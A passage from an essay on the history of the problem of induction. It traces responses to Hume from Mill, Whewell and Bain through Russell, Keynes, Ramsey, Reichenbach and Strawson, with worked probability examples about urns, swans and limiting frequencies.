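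Mill's defence works only if each individual inference has some strength. Hume's question applies even to the first inference, from a few burned fingers to the next flame, made before anyone had established that nature is uniform. If the earlier burns are no evidence about the next flame, then a thousand successful inferences of this kind are no evidence about nature as a whole. If they are some evidence, Mill can build on them, but he has then assumed the principle of induction. So his defence answers the charge that he uses uniformity to prove uniformity. He shows that experience can support the claim that nature is uniform, provided that observed cases are evidence about unobserved ones. He gives no reason to accept that proviso, and Keynes thought that Mill had never appreciated the full force of Hume's attack.

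### Whewell on what the mind adds

Whewell disagreed with Mill about what an induction is. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) and a short book about Mill's *Logic* (1849), he argued that it involves more than extending a pattern from observed cases to the rest. His favourite example was the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who had a long list of observed positions of Mars but had to think of an ellipse himself and then see that the positions fitted it. Whewell held that every real induction involves a general conception given "not by the phenomena, but by the mind" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought this also showed that induction can't rest on instinct, because instinct works blindly, while Kepler had to understand the idea he was using.

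Mill replied that the path of Mars already had this shape, so Kepler had only described what was there. Both could be right. The planet may move in an ellipse whether or not anyone thinks of one, but a list of its positions isn't enough to establish that the path is an ellipse. Any finite number of points lie on infinitely many curves, which give different positions for Mars next month. Mill had admitted that the difficulty lies in finding the right description. Whewell's example suggests that we can't find it just by collecting more cases.

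But this does not justify the prediction about next month. The mind also supplies wrong conceptions, such as the circles that astronomers used for centuries before Kepler. Whewell thought we prove a conception as we prove a guess at a riddle, by showing that it agrees with the facts. However, we can check it only against facts that somebody has already observed, so Hume can ask why agreement with these is evidence about facts nobody has observed.

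Whewell made a stronger claim about the most general truths. He thought we know that every event *must* have a cause because we cannot even imagine the contrary, and that experience could never show this. Mill answered that long habit can make an association look necessary, and that we can imagine an event without a cause. Mill seems to have been right. Whewell soon retreated to the weaker claim that scientists everywhere accept such truths. This is close to Reid's appeal to general consent, and so to the Scottish approach that Whewell had found inadequate.

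### Bain's postulate

Bain, a professor of logic at Aberdeen, followed Mill on many points but gave up trying to prove uniformity from experience. In his *Logic* (1870) he wrote that every induction includes a leap from some cases to all, which he called "the hazard of Induction". Henry Aldrich and Richard Whately had tried to avoid this leap. They started from the premise that the magnets they had observed, together with those they had not, attract iron, and concluded that all magnets do. Bain objected that this premise assumes what they needed to prove.

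Bain's own premise was that what has been will be, and he saw that it was open to the same complaint. He replied that every kind of reasoning has some ultimate principle, so we should expect any attempt to prove this one to beg the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "We can give no reason, or evidence, for this uniformity", and that we should adopt it as "the finishing postulate".

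Bain postulated only that what nobody has ever found to fail, despite ample opportunity to search for exceptions, will always be true. On this view, experience serves only to eliminate false uniformities, such as that all swans are white, and we presume the remaining ones true. This fairly describes how careful people treat general laws. But surviving a search shows only that a law has held so far, and Bain still relies on the postulate alone to extend it to the future.

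Bain's reason for adopting the postulate without evidence was practical. Without it, he thought, we could not take the smallest step or pursue any goal. A thirsty person reaches for water because they expect it to do what it did before. This shows that people need some expectations in order to act, but it is much weaker support for these particular ones. Someone who expected water to do the opposite of what it had always done could also make plans, and how nature behaved would determine whose plans succeeded. Needing to believe something is also no evidence that it is true, just as a tenant's need for money by Friday is no reason to think it will arrive.

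Bain could have accepted this last point, since he said that his reason was not a theoretical one. Both he and Reid stop at a principle they can't prove, but Reid thought it had as much authority as reason, while Bain claimed only that we can't live without it. But his postulate is stronger than life requires. The thirsty person only needs to think that water will *probably* help, which follows if an unbroken record makes its continuation probable. The discovery of black swans doesn't threaten that weaker assumption, but to defend his own postulate Bain would have to reply that nobody had searched hard enough.

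## 1912–1926: Russell's self-evident principle and Ramsey's reply to Keynes

Bain had postulated that a uniformity will always hold if nobody has found an exception after a thorough search. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell made the much weaker claim that past cases make the next one probable, and he thought people could see this without proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his chapter on induction never mentions Hume, though much of its argument is Hume's.

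Russell's principle has two parts. Suppose people have often found A together with B and have never found A without it.

(a) The more such cases there have been, the more probable it is that the next A will be B.

(b) With enough cases this becomes nearly certain, and its probability approaches certainty without limit.

Russell claimed the same for the general law that every A is B, but this is less obvious. If all proportions of white balls in an urn are equally likely at the start, then after a hundred white draws the next ball is almost certainly white. Yet the probability that the next hundred are all white is only 101/201, or about a half, and for the next ten thousand it is about one in a hundred. The probability that every future draw will be white is zero, however many white balls have been drawn. To get Russell's result, we have to give the law itself a probability above zero at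 the start. Suppose we give a probability of 1/100 to the urn containing only white balls, and spread the rest evenly over the other proportions. The probability of the law is then about 0.5 after a hundred white draws and 0.91 after a thousand.

### Why experience can neither refute nor prove the principle

Mill thought the induction about white swans could not have been good, since its conclusion was false. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes called this a misunderstanding of what inductions claim, and Russell would have agreed. The first black swan gave Europeans new data but didn't show that they had misjudged the old data, because improbable things sometimes happen. Being dealt a royal flush, for example, doesn't show that royal flushes are common.

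Keynes extended this to a long series of failures. If inductive predictions kept going wrong, people would have to take these failures into account in later inductions, but the earlier evidence would still have supported the earlier conclusions. This argument would protect a bad principle equally well. Someone who practised counterinduction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly been observed, could also dismiss each failure as an improbable event. So the fact that experience can't refute the principle doesn't count in its favour.

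Russell also denied that experience could prove the principle. He rejected Mill's appeal to our experience of what was once the future, because all of that experience is of "past futures". Appealing to science doesn't help either. The laws of motion and gravitation have fewer exceptions than everyday generalisations, since they account for rising balloons as well as falling stones, but our reason for trusting them tomorrow is that they have held so far. Russell thought we have the same reason for believing that every event has a cause, which Kant had tried to establish a priori.

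### The argument by elimination

Russell concluded that we must either accept the principle for its "intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations about the future. He accepted it. His reasoning, which is spread over several chapters, comes to this:

1. People are justified in expecting bread to nourish them.
2. They are justified in this only if they know the principle of induction.
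3. They can't know the principle from experience, because every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on it.
4. They can't derive it from anything simpler and more evident.
5. Whatever people know, they know from experience, by deriving it from something else, or because it is evident in itself.
6. So the principle of induction is evident in itself.

Russell thought deduction also relied on a principle that nobody could prove without using it, so he didn't think he was making a special exception for induction. In his example, two men agree that if yesterday was the 15th then today is the 16th. A diary shows that yesterday was the 15th, so they conclude that today is the 16th. They are relying on the principle that whatever follows from a truth is true, and the lack of an independent proof doesn't make anyone think this principle unjustified. Reid had also compared induction with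 reasoning, but he thought people trusted induction by instinct and that its principle lacked the intuitive evidence of a mathematical axiom. Russell thought people could see that the principle of induction was true.

Russell allowed that experience has a part in this. A child learns that two and two are four from a particular pair of couples, then realises that it doesn't matter which things are counted. The couples draw the child's attention to the truth but aren't the evidence for it. Russell's test for whether cases are evidence was whether more of them make us surer. More couples don't make us surer that two and two are four, but we would need more than one death to be confident that all men are mortal. Russell didn't apply this test to the principle of induction. People do seem to trust induction more as it goes on working, which might suggest that the principle fails the test, but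 perhaps they are only becoming surer that nature is regular, which is a different claim.

The argument assumes that induction is justified. Russell pointed out that otherwise we would have no reason to expect to fall if we jumped off a roof, or to assume that a friend's body was not now inhabited by the mind of an enemy. A determined sceptic would accept this loss. It is still quite reasonable to start from the assumption, since the claim that bread is a better breakfast than a stone is more obvious than the soundness of any philosophical argument against it. But someone who starts there does not answer the sceptic, because they are asking where the justification comes from while assuming that there is some.

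The argument also works only if the list in the fifth step is complete. Reliabilists and entitlement theorists would deny that it is, because they think people can be justified in expecting bread to nourish them without being able to see that any principle is true. Anyone who revives Russell's argument, as the American philosopher Michael Huemer later did, has to rule out these views too.

### How evident is the principle?

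An argument by elimination would be more convincing if the principle of induction also struck people as plainly true. Russell admitted that it is less self-evident than some other principles, such as the principle that whatever follows from a true premise must be true. He thought self-evidence came in degrees. When a horse trots away down a hard road, we are at first certain that we hear its hoofs, then we wonder whether we are imagining them, and at last we are certain that we hear nothing. Russell suggested that only the highest degree of self-evidence guarantees truth. Lower degrees create a presumption of truth, and when two claims conflict, we should keep the more self-evident one.

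Russell also thought that particular cases are usually more evident than general principles. It is more obvious that a rose can't be both red and not red than that nothing can both have and lack a property. Similarly, most people who would hesitate over the two parts of Russell's principle have no doubt that the next loaf will probably nourish them. This helps Russell somewhat, since the evident cases may lead people to see the principle. But someone might also conclude from them that people judge each case separately and need no general principle.

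Russell's admission creates a problem for part (b). Suppose someone is 90% sure that earlier draws are evidence about later ones, and thinks that if they are not, the next ball is as likely to be black as white. This person can never be more than 95% sure that the next ball will be white, because on Russell's view no number of white balls could make them surer of the principle. So their confidence can't approach certainty without limit unless they are already certain of the principle. Russell later replaced his single principle of induction with several postulates about nature.

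### What "probable" means

In 1912, Russell didn't explain what he meant by probability, beyond saying that it is relative to data. Howard Sankey argues in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* that this leaves Russell with a dilemma.

If probability is degree of belief, the principle is that the more often people have found A with B, the more strongly they believe that the next A will be B. Sankey grants that we can know this a priori, because we can tell by introspection how strongly we believe something. But the strength of a person's belief has no bearing on what colour the next swan will be. Sankey may even be granting too much, because I can learn by introspection only about my own beliefs so far, and I have to observe other people to find out how their beliefs change.

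Probability might instead be frequency. If a region has many rabbits and very few koalas, a driver who crosses it will probably see a rabbit and probably won't see a koala, whatever the driver believes. The principle is then a claim about the world, that a correlation among observed cases indicates how often As in general are B. But Sankey thinks that asking whether this claim is true amounts to asking whether nature is uniform, and that nobody can find out by thought alone.

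Sankey is surely right on this last point, but neither reading fits Russell's swans. By probability, Russell seems to have meant the degree to which the data support the conclusion. He didn't mean frequency, because the discovery of black swans in Australia changed how probable it was, given what Europeans knew, that the next swan would be white, without changing the proportion of swans that are white. He didn't mean strength of belief either, since he thought a person's expectations might be stronger or weaker than their data warranted.

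Sankey considers a similar view, that probability is the degree of belief a person is justified in having. Sankey replies that if a person can tell by reflection how well justified they are, perhaps they can know the principle a priori, but nobody has established that this sort of justification is relevant to whether the next A will be B.

If a hundred white draws strongly support the claim that the next ball is white, then they are relevant to whether it is white, because that is what supporting a claim is. If Sankey also wants an assurance that well-supported predictions will mostly come true, that is a demand for the uniformity of nature again, which the principle of induction was never meant to provide. It would still be little comfort that our predictions had been reasonable if they turned out to be almost always false. But this is not a reason to think that the principle is false, or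 that we can't know it. A more pressing question is whether there is any such thing as the degree to which data support a conclusion, and if so, how anyone could know about it.

### Keynes on perceiving probability

Keynes, now better known as an economist, had a theory of this. It began as a dissertation he submitted at Cambridge in 1908 and then revised with the help of Russell's comments. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad recalled in a *Critical Notice* (1922) going over the proofs with Keynes and Russell in the summer of 1914, before Keynes left to advise the government during the war. The book appeared in 1921.

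In "The Meaning of Probability", the first chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes compared probability to distance. A claim is probable only in relation to some evidence, just as a place is three miles away only in relation to another place. If knowing the evidence h justifies a degree of belief α in the conclusion a, he wrote a/h = α. What evidence people have depends on their circumstances, but once the evidence is fixed, so is the probability, whatever anyone thinks. Keynes thought that when we say Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we are claiming that a logical relation holds between Darwin's evidence and his conclusion, and not just that we feel inclined to agree with him. This relation is like the one between the premises and conclusion of a proof, but weaker. He didn't think anyone could define it in simpler terms.

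Russell's principle requires this meaning of "probable", and Sankey's dilemma doesn't apply to it. But Keynes still had to explain how people know these relations. In his second chapter, *Probability in Relation to the Theory of Knowledge* (1921), he argued that to have a rational degree of belief that the next ball is white, we must know that our evidence makes this probable to that degree. We may be able to break the argument into smaller steps, but at each step we have to perceive directly that one claim supports another. He conceded that some people may be better at this than others, and that there may be probability relations nobody can perceive.

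Keynes thought repetition did very little by itself, so he did not add that we simply perceive that a hundred white draws support the claim that the next ball will be white. In the chapter *Pure Induction*, he argued that repeated cases can raise the probability of a law only if the law already has some probability, however small, from another source. He criticised the logician William Stanley Jevons for assuming that any hypothesis we know nothing about is as likely to be true as false.

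Keynes thought the starting probability usually comes from analogy, meaning how the cases resemble each other and differ. Hume had asked why a hundred similar eggs should support a conclusion that one egg does not. Keynes answered that they wouldn't if we knew the eggs were alike in every way. He said Hume should have tried eggs from the town and the country, in January and in June. If they all taste the same, the season and the place probably make no difference. Even when we don't know how the eggs differ, another egg helps because it may differ from the others in some way that matters.

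This is a better account of careful reasoning than Russell's, which only counts cases. But eliminating differences one at a time makes no progress if there are infinitely many. Keynes therefore needed to assume that the variety in nature is limited. If the properties of birds come in a finite number of groups whose members always occur together, there is some chance that being a swan and being white belong to the same group, and each white swan raises that chance. If there were infinitely many independent properties, the chance might be zero to begin with, and no number of white swans would raise it.

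Keynes called the assumption of limited variety the inductive hypothesis. He pointed out that it doesn't have to be certain. If it has some initial probability, people can use their experience of a regular world to raise that probability without arguing in a circle. Mill had needed his first inductions to have some strength of their own, and Keynes could explain where that strength came from.

But the inductive hypothesis must get its initial probability from somewhere other than experience. Keynes suggested that we see directly that it applies to the objects of our experience, just as we see that a mere difference in time or place can't affect what things do. He admitted that he had no "perfectly adequate reason" to offer, and hoped that the certainty of induction came from "some valid principle darkly present to our minds".

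So Keynes asked his readers to see that the world contains only a limited variety of things, whereas Russell had asked them to see that some evidence supports a conclusion. Sankey could fairly ask how thought alone could discover that the world's variety is limited. Keynes could reply that his argument requires only that limited variety has some probability, which is much easier to accept. He also proposed a modest standard for claims that people find evident. If something appears true and there is no evidence against it, its appearing true is some reason to think that it is. Without that presumption, he thought, we could not have even probable knowledge.

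### Ramsey's reply

Frank Ramsey got to know Keynes as an undergraduate at Cambridge and reviewed the *Treatise* in 1922. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* explains that he already denied then that people perceive Keynes's relations or grasp them intellectually. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, he wrote more bluntly, "I do not perceive them". He suspected that others didn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation holds between any two claims.

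Ramsey thought people disagreed most about the simplest claims, whose logical relations should be the easiest to perceive if we perceive such relations at all. Nobody, he argued, can say with any confidence what probability "this is red" gives to "that is red". People agree about the general laws of probability, such as how to add and multiply probabilities, but not about particular cases. Ramsey compared this to a world in which everyone knew geometry but nobody could tell whether a given object was round or square. To judge how probable one claim made another, he imagined knowing only the first and asked himself how confident he would then be of the second, rather than looking for a relation between the two.

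Patrick Suppes points out in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that this is a psychological argument. Ramsey reports what he finds by introspection, and Keynes had already allowed that people differ in their powers of logical intuition. But that is a weak reply to Ramsey, because a palm reader could also claim to perceive a connection that other people can't see.

The argument from disagreement is stronger against Keynes than against Russell. People disagree about exact probabilities, but hardly anyone thinks that a hundred white draws make a white ball less likely than two white draws do, and the principle of induction requires only comparisons like this. Ramsey would not have denied that people agree about such comparisons, but he explained the agreement by their having the same habits. If shared habits are enough to explain the agreement, it isn't evidence that people all perceive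 the same relation.

De Canson sets out a further objection from Ramsey. In a valid proof, the step from premises to conclusion is justified because the premises already contain the conclusion. Ramsey thought it absurd that the premises of an inductive argument could *partially* contain its conclusion, so he rejected the idea that induction is like deduction but weaker. This is an objection to explaining evidential support as a weaker form of proof, as Keynes sometimes did when he wrote that a very probable conclusion "very nearly follows". But it doesn't exclude a relation of support that doesn't involve containment, and Keynes had said that his relation was new and indefinable.

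### Induction as a useful habit

Ramsey replaced Keynes's relations with degrees of belief, which he measured by how far a person is prepared to act on them. He proved that the laws of probability are rules for keeping such beliefs consistent. For example, suppose someone is two-thirds confident that the next ball will be white and two-thirds confident that it won't be. They would pay £2 for a ticket that pays £3 if the ball is white, and the same for one that pays £3 if it isn't. If they buy both, they lose £1 whatever happens.

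But consistency doesn't require anyone to reason inductively. A person who becomes more confident that the next ball will be black each time they draw a white one can have consistent beliefs, if they started with suitable prior probabilities. Ramsey knew this, and according to de Canson he thought it meaningless to ask whether a person's initial degrees of belief are justified. He therefore wanted a second kind of logic, a "logic of truth", about how people should think if they want their beliefs to fit the facts.

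Ramsey thought that people form opinions by habit, and that we should judge a habit by how often it leads to true opinions. Suppose someone who sees a yellow toadstool always expects it, with some degree of confidence, to be unwholesome. The best degree of confidence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Ramsey judged induction, a much more general habit, in the same way. He thought it reasonable because it leads on the whole to true opinions, or at least does so more often than other habits would. He took much of this from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose pragmatism he had adopted from 1924, as Gerrard describes in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*.

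This is an early form of reliabilism, and it abandons a priori justification of induction, because whether a habit leads to truth depends on what the world is like. Ramsey thought Hume had proved that formal logic can't justify induction, and he didn't regard this as a scandal.

People can find out whether induction leads to truth only by looking at how it has done so far and expecting it to go on in the same way. Ramsey accepted this circularity as harmless. He compared it to testing someone's memory, which is useless unless we remember the results. Such an argument is now called rule-circular because it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable.

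The comparison with memory is good up to a point. A memory test can come out badly, and the record of induction could have been much worse than it is, so checking either is a real test. But the bread eater in Hume's argument could have said the same, and both checks reassure only people who already treat a good record as a reason for trust. Ramsey could accept this more easily than Russell, because on Ramsey's view induction is reasonable if it leads to truth, whether or not anyone has shown that it does.

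Ramsey died in 1930, at the age of 26. *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) quotes a later discussion of Ramsey's work in which Keynes conceded that the laws of probability are rules for consistent degrees of belief. "So far I yield to Ramsey", he wrote. But he didn't think that calling induction a useful mental habit fully explained it.

He seems to have been right about this. Suppose that the regularities of nature all break down tomorrow, and that for the rest of history expecting the familiar leads mostly to false beliefs. Induction would then be a bad habit, judged by its results over the whole of history, and today's expectation that bread will nourish us would be a product of it. Yet that expectation seems just as reasonable today, whatever happens tomorrow. Ramsey could say that only the results up to now should count, but he would have to explain why, and it is hard to see how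 he could do so without mentioning what the evidence supports.

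## 1938–1952: Reichenbach, Russell and Strawson ask for a weaker justification

Ramsey thought induction was a good habit because it mostly leads to the truth, though he had to rely on induction to check this. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, also asked whether induction is a good habit, but wanted an answer that didn't depend on induction. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he agreed with Hume that nobody can show that inductive conclusions will be true, or even usually true. He thought we could still show that induction is our best bet. Russell in 1948 and Strawson in 1952 also gave up trying to show that induction is reliable. Russell relied instead on a few assumptions about nature, and Strawson argued that reasoning inductively is reasonable by definition.

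### Reichenbach's bet

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his book, Reichenbach describes a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else can. The patient has good reason to have the operation, even though it may fail. Reichenbach admits that the doctor must have learned by induction that nothing else can save the patient. To justify induction itself, he needs a proof from logic and definitions alone that it will succeed if anything can.

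To give this proof, he made the aim of prediction more precise. He took it to be finding limiting frequencies. Suppose we could go on drawing balls from the urn for ever, and let f(n) be the proportion of white balls among the first n draws. The limiting frequency is p if f(n) gets as close to p as we like and then stays that close. More exactly, for every margin ε greater than zero, there is a number N such that

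|f(n) − p| < ε for every n ≥ N

Reichenbach's method, now known as the straight rule, is to take the observed frequency as the estimate of the limit. After 60 white balls in 100 draws the estimate is 0.6, and it changes as more draws come in. The proof that this works is very short:

1. Suppose that there is a limiting frequency p, and choose any margin ε.
2. By the definition of a limit, there is an N such that f(n) is within ε of p from the Nth draw onwards.
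3. The straight rule's estimate after n draws is f(n).
4. So from the Nth draw onwards, the estimate is always within ε of p.

If there is no limiting frequency, no method can find it. So the straight rule will find the limit if any method can, and we lose nothing by using it.

Some rules do fail this test. A simple form of counterinduction takes the limiting frequency of white balls to be 1 − f(n), so if 90% of the draws are white in the long run, its estimates will settle on 10%. Salmon (1957) points out in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* that persistent counterinduction leads to the right answer only if the limit is one half. The simple form also leads to contradictions. If each side of a die has come up in a sixth of the throws, it gives every side a frequency of 5/6, and these add up to five instead of one.

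Herbert Feigl, another philosopher of science, called this kind of justification vindication. We vindicate a rule by showing that it suits our purposes, whereas we validate an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule. Reichenbach accepted that vindication gives us a reason to act on a prediction but not to believe it. He called the prediction a posit, which we treat as true the way a gambler backs a horse. Our most basic posits are blind, because we don't know how good the bet is. Reichenbach was glad that most people believe their inductions will succeed, since the belief leads them to act as they should, but he wrote that "as philosophers we know that such a belief is not justifiable". This gives up a lot, because someone who asked for a reason to believe that the next loaf will nourish them still doesn't have one.

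Reichenbach thought scientists use some inductions to correct others, rather than simply extending each observed frequency. Pincock (2021), in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*, describes Reichenbach's example of carbon. Suppose we have heated many substances and all of them melted except carbon. The carbon samples alone suggest that carbon never melts, but scientists infer from the wider record of other substances that it would melt if we made it hot enough. According to Reichenbach, though, every such correction introduces new blind posits, and the whole system of knowledge is in the end a blind posit too.

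### Other rules and the short run

The proof works equally well for infinitely many other rules. If there is a limit, any rule whose estimates differ from the straight rule's by a correction that shrinks to zero as the draws go on will reach the same limit. For example, someone might always pretend that they had drawn 9,900 black balls before they started. After a hundred white draws, they would estimate the frequency of white at 100/10,000, or 1%, while the straight rule gives 100%. After 9,900 white draws their estimate would be 50%, and after a million it would be 99%. By pretending to have drawn enough black balls, we can get an estimate as low as we like after any given number of real draws. The proof also works for more sensible rivals, such as the calculation that treats all proportions as equally likely at the start, whose estimates also converge with the straight rule's.

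Reichenbach knew this, but he preferred the straight rule because it was simpler to use, though simplicity doesn't make its estimates more accurate. He also thought it carried the smallest risk, since an arbitrary correction might delay the approach to the limit. But a correction might also speed it up. To show that leaving it out is safer, Reichenbach would need a reason to think that early frequencies are usually close to the limit, and that is roughly what Hume had asked for.

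A more basic difficulty is that nothing follows about any finite number of draws. We can put any hundred results at the front of an infinite series without changing its limit. So a run of a hundred white balls is compatible with any limit from zero to 100%, and Reichenbach's proof gives us no reason to favour one. The limit requires a suitable N for every margin, but N could be larger than the number of loaves that anyone will ever eat. Pincock quotes Russell's complaint that claims about such limits are "forever unascertainable". Russell preferred to define chances by the proportions in finite classes of actual events, which people can count.

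Reichenbach replied that a series that settles too late for human beings is no worse for them than one that never settles. We don't know that we are in either situation, so we may as well bet that the frequency will settle in time. This helps against some rival rules. If frequencies settle within ten thousand draws, someone who pretends to have drawn 9,900 black balls will still be far from the truth at that point. But someone who pretends to have drawn only a hundred would estimate 50% white after a hundred white draws and 99% after ten thousand, which is good enough for most purposes. That person's estimate after a hundred draws is still very different from the one induction gives, and people have to decide what to eat long before they have seen ten thousand loaves.

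Reichenbach also compared us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. He should cast his net, because if he doesn't he is certain to catch nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Marc Lange's objection that this assumes he has nothing to lose by trying. If he might lose his net on the rocks, he would want to know his chances of catching anything. Similarly, making no prediction may be better than betting on one that could kill us if it is wrong, depending on how likely the prediction is to be true. Reichenbach thought we had no way of knowing how likely our most basic posits are to be true.

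### Could another method work where induction fails?

Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon thought the argument was the most promising reply to Hume, but didn't accept it as it stood. Hitchcock (2017), in *Introductory Essay*, summarises the argument as the claim that if any rule for drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence is reliable, then induction is. This claim is broader than the one about limits. The philosopher Max Black had objected that people can want to predict the future without caring about limiting frequencies. Salmon replied that to refute Reichenbach, Black would have to describe a possible world in which some other method worked and induction did not.

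Suppose someone draws one white ball, then two black, then four white, then eight black, with each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of white balls will swing between about a third and two thirds forever, so there is no limit to find with the straight rule. A clairvoyant might still predict every ball correctly.

Reichenbach replied that the clairvoyant's successes form a series of their own. If she is always right, the frequency of success in this series is 100%, and we will find that by using the straight rule. He also thought that we could break down a swinging series into simpler ones that have limits. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Brian Skyrms, points out that even if we can use induction to learn that the clairvoyant is reliable, it doesn't follow that induction about the colours would do as well as she does. If she never told anyone her predictions,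 we would have no record to learn from. Gerhard Schurz later developed Reichenbach's idea into meta-induction, which weights the available methods by their past success.

As Salmon points out in *The Problem of Induction*, the argument is "impossibly vague" when stated loosely, because it leaves open what counts as induction or success. When we make it precise, it justifies far too many rules.

Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, is more sympathetic. Huber thinks that all rules of reasoning, including deductive ones, are justified only as means to some end, as giving up smoking is justified for people who want to avoid lung cancer. Hume's argument is about whether we can show that induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions, and Huber thinks we could justify induction by proving something else about it. That may be right, but the end has to be one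 that people have. Reichenbach's proof gives a good reason to use the straight rule to someone who wants to find a limiting frequency eventually and doesn't mind how long it takes, but most people who expect bread to nourish them want to be right about the bread they eat today.

### Why Russell gave up his principle

Russell was in Los Angeles in 1939–40, when Reichenbach taught there, and took Reichenbach's work seriously. But in a reply published in 1944, he wrote that he didn't see how it helped to think of knowledge as a tool for prediction. He thought a tool that didn't predict what actually happens was "no better than astrology". He saw no way out of "a dogmatic assertion that we know the inductive principle", except to throw away almost everything in science and common sense.

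According to Pincock, Russell discovered soon afterwards, while thinking about Reichenbach's work, that the principle was false unless he restricted it. Suppose we have seen a hundred swans, all white. By Russell's 1912 principle, the next swan is very probably white too. But the hundred swans also belong to the class of white things other than the next swan we will see. By the same principle, the next swan very probably belongs to this class, which is impossible because the class excludes it.

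Russell put this in terms of how often inductions succeed. He claimed that most of the classes that contain all the observed cases leave out the next one. If we count every possible class once, the correct figure is exactly half, since for each class that includes the next swan there is another that differs only in leaving it out. Even so, observing a hundred swans would then be no better than observing two. The objection doesn't depend on defining probability as frequency. If probability is the degree to which the data support a conclusion, as Russell seems to have thought in 1912, the same hundred swans still can't strongly support both conclusions. Nelson Goodman independently found a similar problem at about the same time, and his version became much better known.

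This may show only that Russell stated the principle too broadly. Nobody who found the principle evident was thinking of classes like "white things other than the next swan". But Russell concluded that science doesn't rest on a general principle of induction, and looked instead for more specific assumptions about the world.

### The five postulates

Russell had already accepted Keynes's view that repeated cases can support a generalisation only if it has some probability to begin with. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), he proposed five postulates that would give this initial probability to the generalisations scientists and ordinary people make, without giving it to every generalisation that anyone could invent. Roughly, they are these:

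1. Quasi-permanence: when something happens, something very similar very often happens close by a moment before or after. If there is a loaf on the table now, there will probably be something much like it there in a second's time.
2. Separable causal lines: we can often pick out a series of events in which one or two members allow us to infer something about the rest. From two glimpses of a rolling ball, for example, we can work out roughly where it was in between.
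3. Continuity: if one event causes another some distance away, a chain of events connects them without gaps.
4. Structure: when many events with the same complex structure occur around a centre, they usually come from an event with that structure at the centre. If everyone in a hall hears the same sentences, there is probably one person speaking them.
5. Analogy: suppose that whenever we can observe both A and B, we have reason to think that A causes B. Then if we observe A where we can't check for B, B has probably happened. Russell used this to infer that other people have minds, since we can see someone else burn a hand but can't feel their pain.

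Russell didn't claim that these were certain or had no exceptions, and most of them are only about what happens often or usually. He arrived at them by asking what people would have to assume if science and common sense are mostly right. His argument by elimination in 1912 had started from a similar assumption. *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science* explains that Russell always assumed science was true or on its way to the truth. He aimed to show how people could come to know what science describes, not to defend science against doubt.

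Russell thought experience could confirm the consequences of the postulates but couldn't establish the postulates themselves, because any argument from experience would rely on them. He explained our knowledge of them biologically. An animal that has often found food after smelling it comes to expect food when it smells it again. It doesn't hold a general belief about causes, but its habits suit a world in which such connections last. Animals whose habits didn't suit the world would tend to die. Russell thought people know the postulates in much the same way, by forming expectations that fit them. Reichenbach had also suggested that natural selection explains why people believe in induction.

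The story about survival comes from biology, so we can't use it to prove the postulates to someone who doubts them. It also explains only why our habits have suited the world so far. Russell could accept these limits, because on his new view people can know things about the unobserved without being able to prove that they know them. Pincock calls this a new sort of externalist justification, and it is close to what reliabilists later proposed.

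This was a large retreat from Russell's 1912 position. The earlier principle was a claim about evidence, but the postulates are claims about nature, and the first would be false if things stopped lasting from one moment to the next. Russell also no longer thought that people knew these claims by intuition, and he relied instead on something much closer to instinct. Pincock rejects the view that the 1948 book only develops the earlier proposal, and he seems plainly right.

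### Is science a matter of faith?

If nobody can justify the postulates, it looks as though people could reject science by adopting different ones. Salmon made this complaint about the view that science is ultimately a matter of faith, which he argued would put the scientific faith "on a par with other faiths". He found it intolerable that the theory of evolution should have no more rational foundation than its rejection by religious fundamentalists. Salmon was attacking people who despaired of answering Hume and didn't mention Russell here, but the complaint applies to anyone who rests science on assumptions they can't support.

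Part of this objection is only a complaint about consequences. It would be very unpleasant if science had no better foundation than astrology, but that doesn't show that it has a better one. Russell could also point out that scientists aren't the only people who rely on his postulates, since a fundamentalist who expects the floor to hold does too. But this shows only that both sides share some assumptions. The fundamentalist could accept all five postulates and add a sixth, that a certain book is never wrong. Russell would need a reason to think that the sixth is worse than the other five. He could say that people can do without the sixth but not the others, but our needing an assumption doesn't make it true, which was also the difficulty with Bain's postulate.

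Another of Salmon's objections, made against Kant's principle that every event has a cause, also applies to Russell. In every American election, someone finds a voting district, say in Maryland, that has always backed the winner. We regard this as a coincidence, because with so many districts there is bound to be one, but we don't think it is a coincidence that windows break when people throw bricks at them. Kant's principle gives us no way to tell which of the two records to trust. Russell's postulates are more specific, and their requirement of a continuous chain of causes counts against the Maryland district. But even with these postulates, we have to rely on what the observed cases support to decide which of many possible causal lines is the real one.

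### Strawson on being reasonable

Strawson thought that people who ask for a justification of induction in general are confused about what they want. If they want proof that the conclusion must be true, they are asking for induction to be a kind of deduction, but if they are asking whether relying on it is reasonable, he thought the answer was trivial.

We do ask whether particular beliefs are reasonable, and we answer by using inductive standards. For example, most of us would accept that someone has good grounds for believing that all ravens are black if they have seen a great many ravens, in many different places, and never one of another colour. Strawson held that these standards are part of what words like "reasonable" mean. He thought it analytic that reasonable people fit their beliefs to the evidence, and that, other things being equal, more favourable cases from more varied circumstances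 make the evidence for a generalisation stronger. He concluded that asking whether it is reasonable to rely on induction is like asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable.

He compared this to a question about the law. We can check whether it is legal to park in a certain street by looking at the law. But it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to consult.

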